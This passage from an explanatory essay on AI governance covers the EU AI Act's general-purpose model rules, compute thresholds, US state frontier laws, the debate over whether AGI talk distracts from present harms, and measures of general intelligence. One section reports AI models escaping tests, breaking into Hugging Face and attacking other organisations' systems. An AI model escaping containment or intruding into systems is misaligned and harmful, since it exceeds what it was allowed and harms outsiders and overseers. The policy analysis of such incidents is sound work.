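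The researchers pointed to harms that had already occurred, and argued that developers' choices about data and design built some risks into the models before any customer used them. They wanted the law to apply to a model throughout its life, and to define general-purpose AI broadly enough to cover more than chatbots. They also objected to letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Council's text had allowed something similar, since a company could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

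This was the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had recommended, between people who supported the same policy but disagreed about why it was right. It is also some evidence that people can have reason to regulate breadth without believing in AGI. The limits of the agreement appeared when officials had to decide which risks developers must test for.

### "Significant generality" and systemic risk

Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023 with two levels of duty. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the final Act, defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products by other developers. The definition mentions but does not require self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word in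 a sentence.

The negotiators separated models from systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* explains. A model is the component that a developer trains, and a system is what a customer uses, including its screens, instructions and filters. The hiring firm is therefore responsible for its tool, and the AI company for the model inside it. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

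According to the European Commission, makers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify it of these models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Under the law, systemic risk arises from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers harm that can spread through the many products built on one model and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

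This definition compares general-purpose models with one another, so a model can qualify by matching its strongest competitors even if all of them fall far short of human abilities. The standard also rises as the technology improves, so in principle a model that was among the best in 2024 could stop counting as having high-impact capabilities without changing.

The law's examples of systemic risk include concerns from both sides of the dispute over present and future AI. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage from the Act that includes help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works and found the same mixture of risks, which they sorted into 13 categories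 ranging from discrimination to irreversible change in human society. They recorded what scholars had written without judging how plausible any of the risks was.

Experts drafted a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to turn this list into tasks for engineers. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, through a process they largely run themselves. During the drafting, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination. The two camps had agreed that the law should cover broad models, but they disagreed about which risks the models' makers should look for. Most leading Western developers signed the code, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI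 models become enforceable* (2026), but Meta did not.

### Drawing the line with arithmetic

"Significant generality" is hard for a company to check in advance, so the Commission uses training compute as a rough sign of it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under guidelines from July 2025, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law itself sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

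Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

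Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the size of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is 63 times the first threshold and a little under two-thirds of the second. Under EU law, such a model is general-purpose but is not presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer could cross the second threshold by training it on about 24 trillion tokens or by making it larger. Three months later, Meta released a version with 405 billion parameters, trained on slightly more data. Its training compute comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the second threshold.

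The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, also has a rationale based on model size. A passage in the Act suggests that a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. By the formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold.

### What compute does not measure

Regulating by compute has practical advantages. A company plans and pays for compute before training starts, so it knows which duties to expect before anyone can test the finished model. Nobody has to agree on a definition of intelligence, and small firms rarely come near the higher threshold.

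But compute measures what goes into a model, while the legal definition depends on what the model can do. When the two conflict, the definition overrides the presumption based on compute. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. Although this is well above the first threshold, the model does not count as general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

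Better methods cause the opposite problem by letting developers get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later, or 1.25 × 10^24, and a model that had it could fall well below the threshold for systemic risk. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing becomes cheaper, including some that are no longer among the most advanced.

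The formula 6ND also misses part of the total, because it covers only one pass through the training data and developers now use a lot of compute in later stages, such as having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. The law counts these stages, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data in the total. It calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's abilities. The total excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, although a model can often solve harder problems when it has more time.

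The Act lets the Commission correct for some of this. It can change the thresholds, and it can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria it must consider, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* and the recital, include:

- the number of parameters, and the size and quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- how autonomously it can act, and which tools it can use
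- how many businesses and individuals use it

The last criterion matters because a mediocre model can do widespread damage if a large share of Europe's firms depend on it. The Commission's research centre published a separate study of reach by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A company whose model is above the compute threshold can also argue that the model is harmless (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The European scheme starts with a Switch, based on compute, and lets officials replace it with something like a Matrix in difficult cases. Direct tests of capability would fit the law's purpose better, if researchers could agree on them.

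### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and also take the company's size into account. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but requires less of developers, mainly that they publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

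California's SB 53 covers foundation models, which it defines partly by the generality of their output. It places the most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature first based its RAISE Act on spending on compute, with a lower threshold for models made by "distillation", training a small model on a large one's answers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to large frontier developers and adds a requirement for independent audits.

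| Law | Models | Developers | Distinctive requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | "Significant generality"; as a guide, over 10^23 FLOP | Any size | Information for firms that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or by decision of the Commission | Any size | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Foundation models over 10^26 FLOP | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use |
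| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Foundation models over 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million in revenue | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier models | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU presumes that Meta's model with 405 billion parameters carries systemic risk, but California's definition of a frontier model does not cover it. The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a new company with rich investors and few customers could train an extremely capable model and still escape the heaviest duties, despite having less experience of safety work than its established rivals. Legislators accepted this gap to protect small firms, although revenue shows what a company can afford and is weak evidence of what its model can do.

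The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar scope, though it was chosen in a different way. Governments commissioned the report at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit on "frontier AI", a term that covered highly capable general-purpose models and any narrow systems that could do comparable harm. Bengio and his co-authors covered only general-purpose AI, because it had advanced fastest and its risks were the least understood. They set no compute threshold, because companies don't need a scientific assessment to determine whether they are breaking the law.

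Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because it has many uses in biology. But it would probably not be presumed general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, because it produces molecular structures, not text, speech, images or video. People who agree to regulate or study AI systems for their breadth can still disagree about how wide a range of tasks a system must perform, and whether many uses within one science are enough.

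### Models that caused harm before their release

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and soon faced a case that their drafters had not clearly foreseen. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

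OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office's questions to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. By early December officials were preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

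Whether the Act applies depends on what the companies were doing when the models escaped. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A separate clause exempts testing before release. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that these exclusions leave a structural gap, because legislators pictured a finished product and the escaped models were still in internal testing.

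One of several replies comes from Pistillo (2025), whose *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* points out that once the law covers a model, its maker must manage systemic risk through the model's whole life, including development before release. Poor precautions during a test could therefore break the law if the tested model later goes on sale or is a version of one already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans similarly told Bloomberg, Stanciuc's source, that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

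A company may also place a model on the market without selling it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes using a model internally, if that use is essential to a product the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. This argument is strongest for a model that already writes a company's code or helps to train its successors, and weaker for one that has only been tested.

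The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about a system's intended use. A model that escapes and hacks a real company is acting outside a laboratory or simulation, but the escape fits the definition badly because nobody planned it as a trial. Pistillo reads the Act as probably exempting tests done before a company makes any internal use of a model, which would help OpenAI and Anthropic if they had not yet used their models internally.

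The duty to report incidents raises the same difficulty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that companies might not have to report future incidents. Regulators cannot rely much on a duty that depends on details such as a model's history, because the next model to escape may have a different one.

The case for the exemption is that researchers need room to try things, and a law on products should not regulate every experiment. That makes sense for most software, which cannot hurt outsiders until somebody ships it. The argument is weaker for a broadly capable agent, which may find a way to act on the world that its testers did not anticipate. California avoided part of the problem by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models. Illinois went further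 and, according to Huxiu, listed development among the activities its law covers, although most of the law's disclosure duties still begin with deployment.

### Breadth without human likeness

None of these laws depends on whether a machine thinks as people do or matches human ability across most tasks. An AGI sold in the EU would be a general-purpose model, almost certainly one that counts as having systemic risk. Legislators can therefore regulate the systems companies are developing towards AGI without taking a position on whether AGI is possible.

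The drawback is that the law has no further level for artificial general intelligence. A machine that could do every office job in Europe would have the same legal status as a large chatbot from 2024. The code of practice comes closest to treating them differently, since signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. But each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, and no public body decides whether it should build such a machine. The laws in force do not name superintelligence, though some legislators and campaigners have proposed rules that would.

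Rules for general-purpose models also cover only part of the pursuit of AGI. They require companies to disclose how they train and test their models, but do not address whether investors' money would do more good elsewhere, whether executives' promises are honest, or who should own a machine that replaces most workers. The Act excludes military AI, and it protects only people, so it does not cover what anyone might owe to a conscious machine.

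Narrow systems still need the older rules about uses, but in 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, while the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. The definition of AI has also narrowed to systems that infer how to produce their output, and an accompanying passage excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If the employer in the earlier example replaces its general model with a hand-written rule that deducts points for career breaks, the AI Act will probably not apply, and the rejected applicant will have to rely on the law against sex discrimination.

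## Does talk of AGI distract from present harms? The debate since 2023

In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers and executives began signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. They also wanted outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real.

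In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Some of the strongest criticism came from people whose work the pause letter cited. In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others had published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They said that companies were already exploiting workers and taking data, that synthetic media were reproducing prejudice,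 and that power was passing to a few people. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

Gebru and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", since its signatories had asked about propaganda and proposed liability for harm caused by AI. But the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, among them the Musk Foundation, a major donor.

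The people giving the warnings did not ask anyone to neglect present harms. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to deal with them, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing them alongside doomsday risks. The dispute is therefore about the effects of the warnings rather than the intentions behind them.

### The argument at its strongest

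The distraction argument is that attention to AGI and existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Officials and journalists have limited time, and a man's arrest because of a software error has much lower stakes than human extinction. A person can accept this argument and still think extinction is a real possibility.

A company can also talk about future machines at little expense. Paying its data labellers more would cost money now, but nobody can yet check whether it has kept a promise about superintelligence. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats. Gebru and colleagues added that describing software as a powerful mind makes the machine seem to blame when its builders are responsible.

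Frightening stories can be good advertising too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of a story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published without mentioning the humans' prompts and interventions. The story appeared in a "system card", a voluntary document that resembles a compulsory safety label. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

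A warning from the head of a large company can take up an official's time whether it is sincere or cynical. Bender was still making the case in 2026, when she described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Technology leaders answer, in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, that they are only warning people about an inevitable future, which is an odd defence because they could decide not to build the technology.

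But companies can also gain from the distraction argument. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement on extinction, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on doomsday. Commercial interest therefore doesn't show which side is right.

### Four alleged effects

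Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the argument into premises that people could check. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate debate on AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
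- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

Another premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it had taken anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. To show that the warnings caused this, a critic would need evidence that investors responded to them, for instance by favouring companies that gave warnings over similar companies that did not. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of a causal link. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Their explanation is plausible for warnings of extinction, but less so for promises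 of AGI, which are a more obvious reason to invest.

Critics who think the warnings raised executives' standing could test this by counting who testified to legislators and met ministers before and after the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues offer no such count. They reply that executives already had power and money, that many academics and politicians also signed the statement, and that tobacco and energy companies have usually played risks down. The comparison with tobacco is weak because cigarette makers denied the harm done by a product already on sale, whereas AI executives were warning mostly about machines they had not built and could still play down the faults of their current ones.

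There is also little evidence on how companies frame the debate. A good test would compare what each company tells officials about present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues instead give two examples. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature. This shows that a company will deal with a present fault that embarrasses it. In the second example, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that restrictive agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety. That fits the distraction argument at least as well, because a company can discuss distant dangers freely while keeping its staff quiet about particular ones. In 2022 OpenAI also told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a year before its chief executive signed the statement on extinction.

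Swoboda and colleagues' best evidence comes from legislation. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. A committee of the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his stated aim was to remove obstacles to American AI companies, not to prioritize the risk of extinction.

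Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction could occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their verdict is fair to the evidence critics had offered by then. But few people had tried to measure whether talk of AGI drew attention away from present harms, so the verdict mostly shows that nobody had proved it did.

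### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

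Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who have just read about extinction should give immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed average ratings.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
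|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
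| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

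The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with Study 3. Participants in every group, including the control group, also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

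The experiment measured individuals' concern, not the budgets, legislative time or research careers that many critics had in mind. It also used ratings, so a participant could rate two dangers equally high without choosing between them. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of months of news. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

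A post on the forum LessWrong draws a stronger conclusion from the experiment. Its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, borrows terms from economics. Bread and butter are complements, because people who buy more of one tend to buy more of the other, while butter and margarine are substitutes. The experiment suggests that worries about AI are at least not substitutes in the minds of survey respondents, though they may still compete for a minister's time.

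### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers for *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* and sorted the harms and risks to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. They criticise international discussions such as the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process for concentrating on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, when researchers had written a great deal about discrimination, exploited labour and the use of natural resources. They call this difference a "visibility gap".

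Hoes and Gilardi's result does not contradict this, because voters can keep worrying about bias while governments meet about other issues. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the two works together in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and treat the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues systematically coded research papers, the latest from October 2023, but not the agendas of the meetings they criticised, so their review documents one side of the gap much better than the other. The UK summit's programme does support their criticism. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that existing international processes and national governments could better address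 bias and misinformation.

Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming rather than local air pollution. That defence is reasonable if somebody else is dealing with the local problem, but it is less reassuring for countries with little power over the companies whose products they use. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models, and suggests that the global South would feel the immediate effects of AI more severely.

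Even a well-documented gap would not prove that talk of AGI had displaced discussion of present harms. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the summit to discuss existential risk, and without that subject he might not have held a summit on AI.

### News coverage since ChatGPT

If warnings of extinction crowded out present harms, the effect should be visible in news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the proportion of articles with language suggesting danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and that the share of language about warnings tripled. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common, but readers learn nothing from these about either extinction or bias.

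In Sweden, at least, coverage of AI's present harms did not shrink as coverage of its dangers grew. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They separated concrete near-term risks from hypothetical or existential ones, and found growing emphasis on the near-term risks from 2022 onwards. If talk of AGI were a distraction, we would expect the opposite, though the sample is small and covers only opinion pages.

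In a much broader study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Risks to society came up most, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories. The ranking combines the months before and after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether one subject pushed out another. It does support critics on one point, since environmental damage, which Bender accuses companies of using their warnings to hide, received even less coverage than existential risks.

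### Which messages move people

Campaigners also ask which risks hold attention, because they want people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages.

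Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were the most receptive to it, existential risk came fourth.

These results make it unlikely that the public is preoccupied with extinction. They don't entirely support the critics either, because inequality, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues wrote about, also ranked in the bottom half. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower a theme's result, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. People can also find a message compelling in a survey without being moved to write to a legislator. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them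 to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children partly to build support for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the usual accusation, since talk of present harms would draw attention to a cause that includes future ones. People who campaign against job losses for their own sake may wonder how long these allies will keep supporting them.

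Experts do not agree on a single greatest risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. All three risks exist already and could become much worse, so they do not fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

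### Attention, money and legislative time

Total public attention to AI can grow, so interest in one danger need not reduce interest in another. When newspapers print more about AI's dangers, the extra articles may replace stories on unrelated subjects, and a reader drawn in by the risk of extinction may go on to read about bias. Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches on AI ethics held steady or grew as interest in existential risk rose. The experiment, the news studies and the message tests all concern this kind of attention, and together they give little support to the distraction argument.

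Money is harder to share, because a grant can be spent only once. But a grant for research on extinction takes money from work on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the amount as more than $600 million, for work on existential risk, but dates the gift to 2024, the year *Politico* reported on it.

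Funders continued to support work on present harms in 2023. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on current harms, without saying over how long. This was about a third of what one man had given to a single institute. The imbalance is real, but these figures do not show that funding for one side reduced funding for the other. They also do not cover research careers, where choosing one area is more likely to exclude the other, because a doctoral student can write only one thesis and the two research communities seldom work together.

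The critics' case is strongest on legislative time, the scarcest of the three, and on space in official documents, which is nearly as scarce. The EU's code of practice and the *International AI Safety Report* each had a limited list of risks. The code made it compulsory to assess loss of control but not discrimination, and the report dropped bias and privacy in 2026. But concern about extinction is not always the reason present harms are left out. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, and it stressed crime and national security.

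The EU decided to postpone its duties for high-risk uses, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission explained that the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready, and many companies had lobbied for a delay. A critic who sees this as an even clearer case of distraction by talk of AGI would have to show that work on general-purpose models held up those standards. European standards bodies were writing the standards, while experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models.

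## Can general capability be defined, measured and set as a goal?

Anyone who wants the ethics or law of AI to cover AGI, or to leave it out, has to say what would count as AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that could rival the human brain and do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Few AI researchers noticed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 as a title for Ben Goertzel's book. Legg has since contributed to several attempts to make general intelligence measurable.

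### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and drew out a common idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are:

- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
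- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, as a game does. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
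- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If one environment needs a program of 10 bits and another needs 20, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so success in the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter thought a measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

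Deep Blue gets a very low score. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The formula therefore distinguishes narrow systems from general ones without referring to human beings.

Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but the test could only approximate the score. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very intelligent agents, but admitted they had no elegant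 solution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The simplest environments may not be those where people need a machine to do well. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormously long program, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score. The formula also has no threshold for human-level intelligence, and its inventors were unsure how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

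### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, went back to comparing machines with people. They graded performance separately from generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a narrow Virtuoso. A system must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks to count as "Competent AGI". The systems of 2024 were one level below, at "Emerging AGI".

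These levels let people discuss progress without agreeing on a single moment when AGI arrives. But Morris and colleagues divided performance into several levels and generality into only two, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Judging whether a system can do "most tasks" also requires a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list strongly influences the result. A chatbot would score better on a list of written tasks than on one drawn from all human jobs.

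### Ten human abilities

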